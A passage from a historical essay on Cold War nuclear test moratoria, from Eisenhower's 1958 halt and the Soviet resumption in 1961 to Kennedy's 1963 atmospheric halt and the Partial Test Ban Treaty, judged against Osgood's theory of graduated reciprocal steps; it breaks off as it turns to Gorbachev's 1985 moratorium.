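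The underground estimates were based on very little evidence. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss in July, pointed out that engineers had fired only one nuclear device underground, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada.

Even so, the conference persuaded American officials that a test halt would be harder to refuse. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a meeting on 8 August records Dulles arguing that a country that went on testing after the experts had agreed on a monitoring system would be left without friends. He said he reached this view regretfully. Quarles still believed that a halt would hurt the United States militarily, but he accepted that the government, by going to Geneva, had implicitly committed itself to stop testing if the two sides could agree on inspection.

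Eisenhower made his decision on 18 August and announced it four days later. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he offered to withhold tests for one year from the start of negotiations, which he proposed for 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. One-year extensions would depend on a working inspection system and on progress in wider arms control. His staff had considered nine months, but Goodpaster noted in *Memorandum of Conference with the President* that so short a halt would look like a rest before the next series.

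In replies to Pravda, which the Soviet mission to the United Nations circulated with Arkadev's *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958), Khrushchev accepted the talks but made a similar objection to a one-year suspension, calling it meaningless because preparing new tests took exactly that long. He complained that Britain had begun a new series on the very day it declared itself ready to negotiate. He said that the West's refusal to follow the Soviet example released Moscow from its promise.

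The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, six months after the decree and one month before the Americans were due to stop. Sobolev, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, circulated a government statement with his *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (1958). In the statement, the Soviet government put American explosions since March at some fifty and claimed the right to match the American and British total one for one. The official American count for those seven months is now about 75, including many very small safety experiments.

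By then, both sides were carrying out as many tests as they could before the talks began. Eisenhower had told Dulles in July that he was inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission add to Hardtack any tests it really needed (Greene, 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). A second series, Hardtack II, ran in Nevada until 30 October. McDonnell counts 17 Soviet tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the negotiations had opened.

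Those last two shots could have ended the moratorium before it started. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, Eisenhower said that they relieved the United States of any obligation to suspend testing, but that it would keep holding back for the time being. Privately he remarked that there had lately been "more testing than thinking". The Soviet Union then stopped testing too.

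### Whether Washington was answering Moscow

On one reading, the United States was responding, belatedly, to the Soviet halt of March. The order of events and the American records both fit this reading. Eisenhower proposed the expert talks in his reply to the Soviet announcement, and even before the experts had reported, Quarles accepted that by entering the talks Washington had committed itself to a halt if the two sides could agree on inspection. An official at the 8 August meeting worried that if Washington delayed, its change of policy would look like the result of Soviet pressure, which to a fair extent it was.

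But the pressure did not work by reassuring anyone. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 382d (Special) Meeting* of the National Security Council, held in October, records Dulles calling the Soviet announcement "phony" from the start. He based this on the view of his brother Allen, the director of central intelligence, that Soviet engineers had probably been ready to continue testing when Moscow declared the halt. The inference is debatable, because if the devices were ready, the Soviet Union gave something up by leaving them unfired for six months. Still, six months was not much longer than its usual gap between test series, and it was too short to mean anything by the standard Khrushchev applied to the American offer.

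On the other reading, the moratorium came from fallout protest, scientific advice and finished test programmes. Dulles was worrying about world opinion before Moscow acted. Eisenhower had said at a 1954 meeting that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a moratorium might put the Russians on the spot, but he had lacked expert support against Strauss and the Pentagon. After Sputnik he upgraded his Science Advisory Committee, and in 1958 it gave him a technical case that a ban was verifiable and useful. James Killian, his science adviser, argued that a halt would preserve the American lead. By the time the United States stopped testing, its laboratories had data from two test series to analyse.

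These explanations are compatible, since the first explains why Washington had to decide in 1958 and the second why it decided as it did. Evangelista concluded from the failed talks of 1955 that the balance inside each government matters more than GRIT allows, and the events of 1958 support that. A similar Soviet announcement three years earlier, with no science advisers to challenge Strauss, would probably have drawn only a public rebuke. The American halt counts as reciprocation, but it resulted from embarrassment in front of third parties and hardly at all from growing trust, which Osgood cared about more.

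The speed of the American response also mattered. Washington took almost five months to make an offer and seven to stop testing, while Khrushchev waited only six before resuming. The three-year halt therefore did not grow directly out of the Soviet gesture of March, which had already lapsed. It began when two governments that had just tested as fast as they could each chose not to respond to the other's last tests with more of their own. In early November Moscow was still far short of the one-for-one total it had claimed a right to conduct. It may have stopped anyway because Eisenhower was holding back, or its autumn programme may simply have been complete.

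### How an unwritten halt lasted

None of the three governments set off a nuclear weapon for the next 34 months, though no document bound them. The arrangement consisted of separate declarations with slightly different terms. The Soviet government had "emphatically" rejected a one-year suspension but then observed one. In late August 1959 the United States extended its halt by two months, to the end of the year. Two days later the Soviet government made an open-ended pledge. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*, it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

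Meanwhile the technical basis for a treaty was weakening. Hardtack II had included underground shots meant to test the Geneva experts' estimates. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the new data put the threshold of detection at about 20 kilotons, not the five the experts had estimated. A ban would need far more detection stations or would have to exempt explosions larger than the Hiroshima bomb. Opponents of a ban also offered theories about how a tester could hide explosions. Burr and Montford note that the pessimistic reading of the data later proved wrong, but it shaped the talks for years.

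American negotiators now wanted more inspections inside the Soviet Union. By the early 1960s their standard figure was 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet figure was usually three. Moscow suspected spying, with some reason, since Eisenhower valued inspection as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The inspections the Americans needed to feel safe from cheating would have made the Soviets feel exposed, so verification became a security dilemma of its own.

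Both sides shifted their positions slightly. In April 1959 the United States proposed a ban on atmospheric tests only, which would need few inspectors. Khrushchev called this deceptive and offered a quota of inspections instead. But in February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, had already told a White House meeting that the United States no longer expected an acceptable treaty and that its tactics were now meant to avoid blame for the failure.

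Fear of blame seems to have discouraged testing, although it is a poor reason to negotiate. Late in 1959 Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, called for underground testing to resume, as Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported. McCone would accept an extension only week by week. Talks between American and Soviet scientists on the new data ended in recrimination. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention first, and that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

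The moratorium was now little more than one government's promise to give notice before testing and the other's promise not to test first. It held because neither wanted to be the first to bring back fallout during the talks. In October 1959 Eisenhower had secretly approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, to begin in January. McDonnell thinks such experiments violated at least the spirit of the halt.

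France had not joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and tested three more by April 1961. Neither superpower treated the first French test as a reason to resume. But the Soviet pledge referred to "the Western Powers", and France belonged to NATO, so the Soviet Union could have used French testing as an excuse to resume its own.

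The negotiations came closest to a treaty in the same weeks. On 11 February Eisenhower proposed a ban on all atmospheric tests and on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American scientists then equated with roughly 20 kilotons. Khrushchev accepted the outline in March, provided that both sides also observed an unverified moratorium of four to five years on smaller explosions. Eisenhower agreed to two years. That left the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, ending hope of agreement at the summit.

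### September 1961

While still a candidate, John F. Kennedy privately promised Eisenhower that he would honour any moratorium he inherited. As president he sent his negotiators back to Geneva with new proposals, but support for resuming tests was growing around him. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would do them too much harm. In May, however, Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff set out the military case that, although the United States might gain little from its own tests, the longer it abstained, the greater the risk that the Soviets would test secretly and pull ahead.

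Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in early June. Khrushchev renewed his threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin and would not accept more than three inspections a year. After he returned, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would seem to blame. In late July Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended preparing to test.

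Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet thermonuclear weapons, later recalled that Khrushchev had already told the weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note objecting that this would help the Americans more, and Khrushchev rebuked him for it in front of the others. The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and resumed testing two days later.

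The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), a televised address by Kennedy, reported more than 40 Soviet tests in two months, most of them in the atmosphere. Russian figures published in the 1990s give 59 for all of 1961. Fourteen of the tests that American scientists analysed had yields of about a megaton or more. The largest, which is still the biggest man-made explosion, had a yield of 58 megatons according to Kennedy and about 50 according to later estimates.

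The Soviet Union could not have prepared such a test series in two days, or even in the seven weeks after Sakharov's meeting. Kennedy said the preparations had gone on secretly for many months. The preparations broke no pledge, because no one had promised to stop designing warheads, and Eisenhower had said openly that American laboratories would continue their work. Resuming tests did break the Soviet pledge of August 1959, unless French tests counted as Western ones, as Moscow now claimed.

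Khrushchev had several reasons to resume testing. His military wanted tests, and a display of very large bombs was useful during the Berlin crisis. The moratorium had also kept the Soviet Union behind the United States in the number of tests conducted. Allen Dulles had estimated in October 1958 that Moscow would need more than 80 further tests to equal the American total. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the side that was behind had proposed stopping. Perhaps Khrushchev expected either a propaganda victory or a treaty that would also keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. By the summer of 1961 he had already won the propaganda victory, and a treaty looked unlikely.

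Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place on the 15th. The series had limited scientific value because engineers had assembled it at short notice and instrumented it poorly. Atmospheric testing needed ships, aircraft and a Pacific test site, and the Americans did not resume it until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests between them in 1961 and 1962.

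### The lesson American officials drew

In his March 1962 address announcing the return to atmospheric testing, Kennedy said Americans now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected halting again while staying ready to test, which his administration had looked into and found impossible. Good scientists in a free society, he argued, would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not stand by waiting for another country to break its word. He implied that a closed state could keep its scientists and laboratories ready, and that a moratorium would therefore favour whichever side was better at preparing in secret.

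This was a serious argument, and the gap between September 1961 and April 1962 supports it, but its emphasis on inspection is less convincing. Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and its atmospheric explosions were impossible to miss. The control posts and site visits that the Americans had sought at Geneva were meant to detect explosions, but the surprise in 1961 was the preparation, which took place in laboratories that no proposed inspector would have entered. A treaty might have helped more by requiring notice before withdrawal and making a breach more embarrassing.

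The damage was also smaller than the anger suggested. Kennedy told his audience that the Soviet tests had not in themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority. He feared what a second series might do if the West made no further progress. That loss has to be weighed against almost three years in which the three governments added no fallout to the atmosphere, relying on declarations that any of them could have withdrawn at any time.

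American officials remembered the Soviet deception of 1961 more than the three years the moratorium had lasted, but they did not rule out every pause. In January 1963, during talks in Washington and New York, Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission to postpone underground tests in Nevada. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he said the United States would stay ready to test at any time and had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed that August. When Gorbachev invited the Reagan administration to join a halt in 1985, its officials still cited the 1961 deception.

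## Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric tests

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 pushed the American and Soviet governments back towards a test ban. In the messages that ended it, Kennedy and Khrushchev each wrote of renewed efforts on arms control. Both countries were close to finishing large programmes of atmospheric tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's guide to its documents from these years, the American series in the Pacific ran from 25 April to 3 November 1962. The last Soviet atmospheric test took place on 25 December.

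### Three inspections or eight

On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three on-site inspections a year. This was a concession, because Moscow had withdrawn its offer of inspections altogether a year earlier. Khrushchev thought he was agreeing to an American figure. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had talked informally with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October, and the Soviets thought Dean had said that Washington would settle for two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes. His aide supported him, but no American record of the conversation exists. According to Dean's account in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Kuznetsov was the one who named two or three, reading aloud in English from a memorandum by Khrushchev.

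The misunderstanding did a lot of harm. Khrushchev complained afterwards that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections in exchange for a treaty, only to find that the Americans wanted more. The Americans had earlier asked for 12 to 20, so they considered 8 to 10 generous. Each side believed that it had just made a concession and that the other had taken it and asked for more. In a private letter the following April, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy suggested that there "may have been an honest misunderstanding between us".

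Further talks in New York in January 1963 made no progress. Burr and Montford note that Kennedy had authorised his disarmament chief, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet delegates would not discuss any number above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single one, and that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were helping to put spies into the Soviet Union. The KGB's recent capture of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets to the Americans and British, probably made agreement harder.

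By April the West was asking for seven inspections a year, four more than Moscow had offered. Closing that small gap would probably not have produced a treaty, because the two sides still had to settle how the inspectors would work. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first, while the Western governments thought they had to settle most of the details before they could agree on one. Project VELA, an American research programme, had also found that fewer small Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than scientists had estimated. Washington took this as a reason to ask for fewer inspections, but Moscow took it as proof that none were necessary.

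A comprehensive ban also faced opposition in Washington. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could achieve or keep superiority in nuclear weapons technology only by testing energetically "in all environments". If they told the Senate this, the treaty would fail. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the country would be at greater risk without a ban than with one, but he could not promise the Chiefs' support.

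### Norman Cousins and the invitation to Moscow

Norman Cousins edited the Saturday Review and campaigned against nuclear testing. In American University's *Norman Cousins* (2023), the historian Peter Kuznick describes Cousins's role in the negotiations. Before Cousins visited Moscow in December 1962, Kennedy asked him to help convince Khrushchev that the president wanted better relations and an arms control treaty. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours. Cousins went back in April 1963, when the dispute over inspections threatened to end the negotiations, and reported on his return that Khrushchev found Kennedy's replies lukewarm.

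Kennedy asked how he could show that he was sincere. Cousins urged him to give a speech calling for an end to the cold war, and on 1 June submitted a 16-page draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, built on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, Kennedy and Sorensen hid the contents from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment because they feared that officials would try to stop the speech. But Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, saw it in time to comment. The Office of the Historian's *June 1963*, a list of documents, includes notes of a telephone call about the draft between Rusk and the White House aide Carl Kaysen on 9 June, the day before Kennedy spoke.

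Meanwhile the governments were arranging talks through ordinary diplomacy. On 15 April Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote jointly to Khrushchev, offering to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow with authority to speak for them. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963) reproduces the letter, which Khrushchev received on 24 April. In separate private correspondence on 30 April, Khrushchev agreed to receive a personal envoy from Kennedy and proposed 10 to 12 June for the visit, according to the notes to *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* (1963).

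Khrushchev took longer to agree to a conference on the test ban itself. *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, attributed the conference to his "surprising endorsement" of a British and American proposal made two weeks earlier. He had therefore accepted the talks before Kennedy announced any halt to testing.

### The promise of 10 June

Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He spent most of the speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitudes toward peace, the Soviet Union and the cold war. He reminded them that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War. In terms close to Osgood's, he described both countries as caught in a "dangerous cycle" in which suspicion on one side bred suspicion on the other.

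Kennedy (1963) made his two announcements near the end of *American University Commencement*. He first said that he, Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed to hold high-level discussions in Moscow, aimed at a comprehensive test ban treaty. He then said that the United States did not propose to test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", and added, "We will not be the first to resume." He said this was no substitute for a binding treaty, but he hoped it would help achieve one.

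Kennedy stopped only atmospheric tests, and underground testing in Nevada continued. Some later accounts describe a broader promise. Bunn (2023), for example, writes in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that Kennedy announced a unilateral stop to nuclear testing until the parties could reach a treaty. The halt had no end date, but it applied only while "other states" also refrained, so an atmospheric test by France or China would have released the United States as fully as a Soviet one.

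Fifteen months earlier, Kennedy had told Americans that the country should never again offer an uninspected moratorium. The 1963 halt was also uninspected, since no inspectors would visit Soviet territory. He could justify the exception because American sensors could usually detect an atmospheric explosion from a great distance. He had also objected in 1962 that a closed society could secretly prepare to resume testing while American laboratories lost their readiness, so he kept the United States preparing for tests during the halt. At a meeting on 18 June, eight days after the speech, officials discussed overseas atmospheric tests and improvements at Johnston Island, a Pacific test site.

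The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) records that Kennedy wanted nobody to do anything before or during the Moscow talks that might damage them if it became known. Officials also noted that some of the underground tests due before September were of a size and type likely to attract attention.

Kennedy needed to persuade Americans as well as Khrushchev. Bostdorff and Ferris (2014), in *John F. Kennedy at American University*, point out that Kennedy's anticommunist speeches had left him little room for compromise, and that he had to change how the public saw the Soviet Union before he could win support for a treaty. In March Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat, had said that concessions on a test ban would "court war". But opinion was already shifting towards a more limited measure. At the end of May, before the American University speech, Dodd and Senator Hubert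 Humphrey introduced a resolution supporting a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, and 32 other senators joined them.

Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the congressional atomic energy committee, still raised the old objection, saying the history of negotiation with communists showed that soft positions achieved nothing. The Press' *TEST-BAN TALKS IN MOSCOW AGREED* (1963) also quotes his complaint about "going hat in hand to Moscow".

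### From the speech to the treaty

The Soviet government first responded by broadcasting a translation of Kennedy's whole speech to its own people and allowing the state-controlled press to reprint it, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. Bunn adds that the authorities switched off the transmitters that normally jammed Voice of America. Publishing the full text was conciliatory, since Kennedy had called communism "profoundly repugnant" and some Soviet claims about America "wholly baseless". Soviet officials had had some time to consider this response because Kennedy's team had consulted them informally in advance.

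On 15 June Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly essay. He sacrificed little by this, because he had long preferred missiles. On 20 June the two governments signed an agreement for a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, soon known as the hotline. The agreement was not a response to Kennedy's speech ten days earlier, since Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea in April and Kennedy had mentioned the proposed link in the speech itself.

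Suspected Soviet tests then threatened the halt. On the day after the hotline agreement, *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21* reported a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Kennedy thought it increasingly probable that Khrushchev had ordered low-yield atmospheric tests. If the evidence was confirmed, Kennedy would find it hard to avoid a public statement, and leaks might force one at any time. In *Message from Macmillan to President Kennedy, June 22*, Macmillan agreed that a series of small tests was possible and worried about having to speak out before the envoys left for Moscow.

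The talks went ahead without a public accusation. Russia's list of Soviet tests, published in the 1990s, has none for 1963, so the events may have been false alarms or experiments too small to count as tests. The episode shows that an atmospheric halt could be hard to check. Large explosions were unmistakable, but at low yields American experts could not be sure within a few days whether the Soviet Union was observing the halt. Had the suspicion become public, Kennedy would have had to choose between looking weak and declaring that the Soviet Union had broken his condition for the halt.

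Khrushchev made the decisive Soviet move in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July. He accused the West of using inspection as a cover for spying and called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would need no inspectors. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The test ban was essentially a Western proposal. The United States had suggested limited bans in 1959 and 1961, and in August 1962 the Americans and British had proposed a draft treaty covering the same three environments. Until late spring 1963, Khrushchev had refused to consider any ban that exempted underground tests.

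Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and Macmillan's envoy, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. They first raised a comprehensive ban, as their instructions required. Khrushchev ruled it out by withdrawing even the two or three inspections he had offered in December. When they suggested safeguards against espionage, he compared them to a cat that promises to leave the bacon alone.

The three governments agreed on a text within ten days. On 17 July the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a right of withdrawal. Washington needed that right to satisfy the Senate, partly because China might soon begin testing. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pressed for the non-aggression pact but eventually agreed not to make the treaty depend on it. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. The next day, according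 to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's June speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs named four conditions for their support:

- an aggressive programme of underground testing
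- strong weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests
- better monitoring of other countries

Kaysen later called this a "high price". In August the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing underground tests of higher yield. One of these, Bilby, had a yield of about 250 kilotons and took place in Nevada on 13 September, eleven days before the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, replacing Kennedy's halt after four months.

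The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had done nearly all of it. France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50 in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Underground testing became routine among the signatories, which led The New York Review of Books (1970) to call the treaty the "outstanding example" of delusion in disarmament negotiations. That judgment is fair about the arms race but too harsh about fallout, the main public complaint, which the treaty greatly reduced.

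### The policy of reciprocal example

A second series of steps followed the treaty. These steps resemble Osgood's scheme more closely than the treaty does, because no one wrote them into an agreement. In December 1963 Khrushchev announced a cut in the Soviet military budget, and the United States said it would also spend less. In January 1964 Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination in November, announced that the United States would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four reactors that made plutonium for weapons. On 20 April Johnson announced further reductions, and Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and make less enriched uranium for weapons. Both sides also withdrew modest numbers of troops from the front lines in central Europe. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

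Bunn stresses that the two sides neither negotiated these steps in detail nor verified them, though they consulted informally before each one. This makes the exchange look more like quiet bargaining than bold gestures, but it also explains why the exchange ran smoothly, since neither government had to announce a cut and then wait publicly for a response that might not come.

The steps required little sacrifice. Johnson justified the January cut by saying that the United States should not stockpile arms beyond its needs, which suggests that he would have wanted some of the cut anyway. The Soviet promise was hard to check because in 1964 a foreign government could not tell how much uranium a Soviet plant was enriching, though it could count atmospheric explosions.

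The wider thaw had begun to slow by late 1963. Amitai Etzioni, whose gradualism resembled Osgood's theory, gave several reasons in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), which the Clinton St. Quarterly essay quotes. He thought the administration feared that public hopes for more agreements were "running too high". Allies objected, West Germany most of all, and an election year was approaching. Moscow had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood, but if it kept matching them it might lose control of the process.

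The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was bitter that Washington had not consulted him about the treaty. He feared that by letting East Germany sign it, the West would in effect recognise the East German state. The non-aggression pact that Khrushchev wanted next would have been much worse for him, because it implied accepting the division of Germany. American officials had decided before the Moscow talks that the pact would divide NATO, so Harriman and Hailsham politely put it off. Osgood's theory called for larger steps at this point, but the obvious ones depended partly on allies who did not want to take them.

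### Etzioni's test of the theory

Etzioni treated the months after the American University speech as a natural experiment. If tension and suspicion kept the arms race going, a modest unilateral gesture with a clear statement of peaceful intent should draw a conciliatory reply, and a series of such exchanges should make negotiated agreements possible. Critics expected the Soviet Union to accept the gesture and either do nothing or demand more.

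Etzioni compared the sequence of American and Soviet steps and found a steady exchange. The day after the speech, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States then dropped its objection to restoring the full status of Hungary's delegation at the United Nations. The bomber announcement, the hotline and the treaty followed. In the autumn there were proposals for cooperation in space, a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit and a large sale of American wheat. Most of these measures had more psychological than strategic value, and neither side gave up anything it could not recover. Etzioni saw this as support for the theory, which predicts that gestures can change the mood before they change the balance of forces.

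The evidence is strongest against the prediction that Moscow would accept the American concession and give nothing back. Moscow replied quickly and more than once, and later offered steps of its own. Soviet leaders did not immediately exploit the American gesture in 1963, though this doesn't show that they had become trustworthy.

Etzioni's case that the speech caused the Soviet steps is weaker. He had proposed the strategy himself in a book published the year before, and he was judging a single episode with no way to observe what would have happened without the speech. Listing the two sides' steps in alternation also makes it easy to mistake parallel actions for responses. The governments had agreed to the Moscow talks and largely settled the hotline before the speech, and the Soviet bomber halt, announced within five days of it, came too soon to reflect much reconsideration of strategy.

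Etzioni also ended his account of the experiment too early. In the Belfer Center essay, Bunn notes that Etzioni missed the initiatives that continued under Johnson, some of which Bunn's father, George Bunn, had described in a law review article. These initiatives support the theory, because they suggest that the pattern survived the slowdown of late 1963 and Kennedy's death. They also make it less clear what ended the pattern. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the American war in Vietnam grew rapidly soon afterwards. Neither event is much evidence about whether graduated restraint can continue for years.

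The Clinton St. Quarterly essay concludes from Etzioni's account that the initiatives succeeded too well and frightened the governments that had made them. That may be partly true, but if the end of the exchange counts as a sign of its success, almost no outcome could count against the theory. A simpler reading is that both governments wanted less tension up to a point, and that by the autumn Washington was near that point. The events of 1963 did not properly test Osgood's most ambitious claim, that small steps can grow into steps that really limit the arms race, because the largest step banned a kind of testing that both sides could replace.

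### Whether Kennedy drew on Osgood

Writers on GRIT often present Kennedy as putting the theory into practice. Bunn wrote in his 2013 essay that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's 1962 book, and in 2023 that the initiative "drew on" Osgood's ideas. He doesn't cite a document, a conversation or a witness in either piece.

The best witness, Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, gave an account that suggests Kennedy was not following GRIT. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly essay, Bundy said in the 1980s that he had only recently learned of GRIT and that the president had planned no other initiatives to follow the speech. Bundy was close to the preparation of American policy in 1963, so he would almost certainly have known if the president had been following a published strategy of graduated steps. He was recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and Kennedy may have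 read or heard about Osgood without telling him. Still, the known sources of the speech are Cousins and Sorensen.

The speech's resemblance to the theory is weak evidence of Osgood's influence, because many people in the peace movement were making similar arguments. Kennedy did follow several of Osgood's rules. He announced a visible, low-risk step as part of a declared change of policy, and he carried it out without waiting for a promise. But he prepared no series of further steps and no plan for what to do if Khrushchev ignored him, both of which are needed to make GRIT a strategy. His halt was also conditional, since one Soviet atmospheric test would have freed him to resume at once, whereas Osgood wanted the initiator to continue for a time without a response.

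Osgood's theory could still be right about 1963 even if Kennedy had never heard of it. But in that case, 1963 is evidence that a conciliatory gesture can draw a conciliatory reply, and weaker evidence about whether a government can carry out Osgood's full programme.

### How much the halt added

Kennedy gave up little. The United States had finished a six-month atmospheric series in November, it was testing underground, and it kept preparing to resume in the Pacific. The halt did involve some sacrifice, because the Joint Chiefs wanted more atmospheric tests, but an American government that meant to go on competing could easily have made the same promise. Kydd's standard is whether an exploiter would have to give up too much to make the gesture, and by that standard the halt was almost no evidence of American intentions. The Soviet Union had finished its own series in December and was not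 testing in the atmosphere either, so Khrushchev could reciprocate, in the narrow sense, without doing anything.

On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a treaty he had refused for years. The terms were those of the previous August, so something else must have changed. After the quarrel over Dean's numbers, he no longer wanted any inspectors, and without them he could get only a ban that exempted underground tests. The Cuban crisis had also given both leaders a strong reason to show that they could agree on something.

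China was probably as important. The Soviet and Chinese parties held bitter talks in Moscow that July, at almost the same time as the test ban negotiations, and Beijing saw the treaty as aimed at China. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate on an emotional subject. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a Polish embassy reception that the treaty would make it possible to call Beijing to account when it exploded its first bomb. Kennedy was also concerned about China, and had told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join in action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

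The CIA's end-of-July list of Soviet motives also included preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and easing tension in Europe, which would allow defence cuts at home. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. None of these motives depended on Kennedy's halt.

The treaty also suited both weapons programmes. McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, and Khrushchev had already tested the largest ever made. Each government could believe it was stopping with an advantage it valued, which made agreement much easier than it would have been halfway through a new series of tests.

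An earlier pause that year suggests that halting tests could do little alone. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada during the inspection talks. This was arguably a greater sacrifice than the June halt, because it delayed tests that were due, yet it brought no Soviet concession. In June he halted atmospheric tests when none were under way, and the treaty followed within two months. The June speech also came after Cousins's second visit and during a worsening quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, but the main difference on the American side was the change of tone, since Washington had already offered a ban without inspections in August 1962.

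There is some evidence that reassurance helped. Khrushchev's own praise was for the positions Kennedy had taken in the speech, and he hoped the president would build on them. He may have found it easier to defend a treaty to his colleagues after an American president had spoken respectfully of Soviet suffering. According to a CIA report of 11 June, a Soviet official working for an international organisation also said the speech had improved the prospects for a ban.

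The halt probably made the speech more credible by backing it with action, and it ensured that the United States would not test in the atmosphere while Harriman prepared for the Moscow talks. If Kennedy had given the speech without the paragraph announcing the halt, the treaty would very likely still have come that summer. Without the speech, it might have come later, or Khrushchev might have held out longer for his non-aggression pact.

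## Gorbachev's 1985–1987 test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up much more than Kennedy, who had halted only atmospheric tests at a time when neither superpower was conducting any. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It abstained for about 19 months, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests. No Soviet or American leader had declared such a moratorium since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

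### A halt that outlived its deadlines

Gorbachev became Soviet leader on 11 March 1985, the day before American and Soviet negotiators opened the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva. Relations were recovering from a low point in 1983, when the Soviets broke off the missile negotiations, but the new talks made little progress. That September Gorbachev told an American magazine that he had stopped testing to break a "vicious circle" and get arms control moving again. Bidgood and Revill conclude that, besides limits on testing, he also wanted better relations with Washington, partly so that the Geneva talks would succeed.

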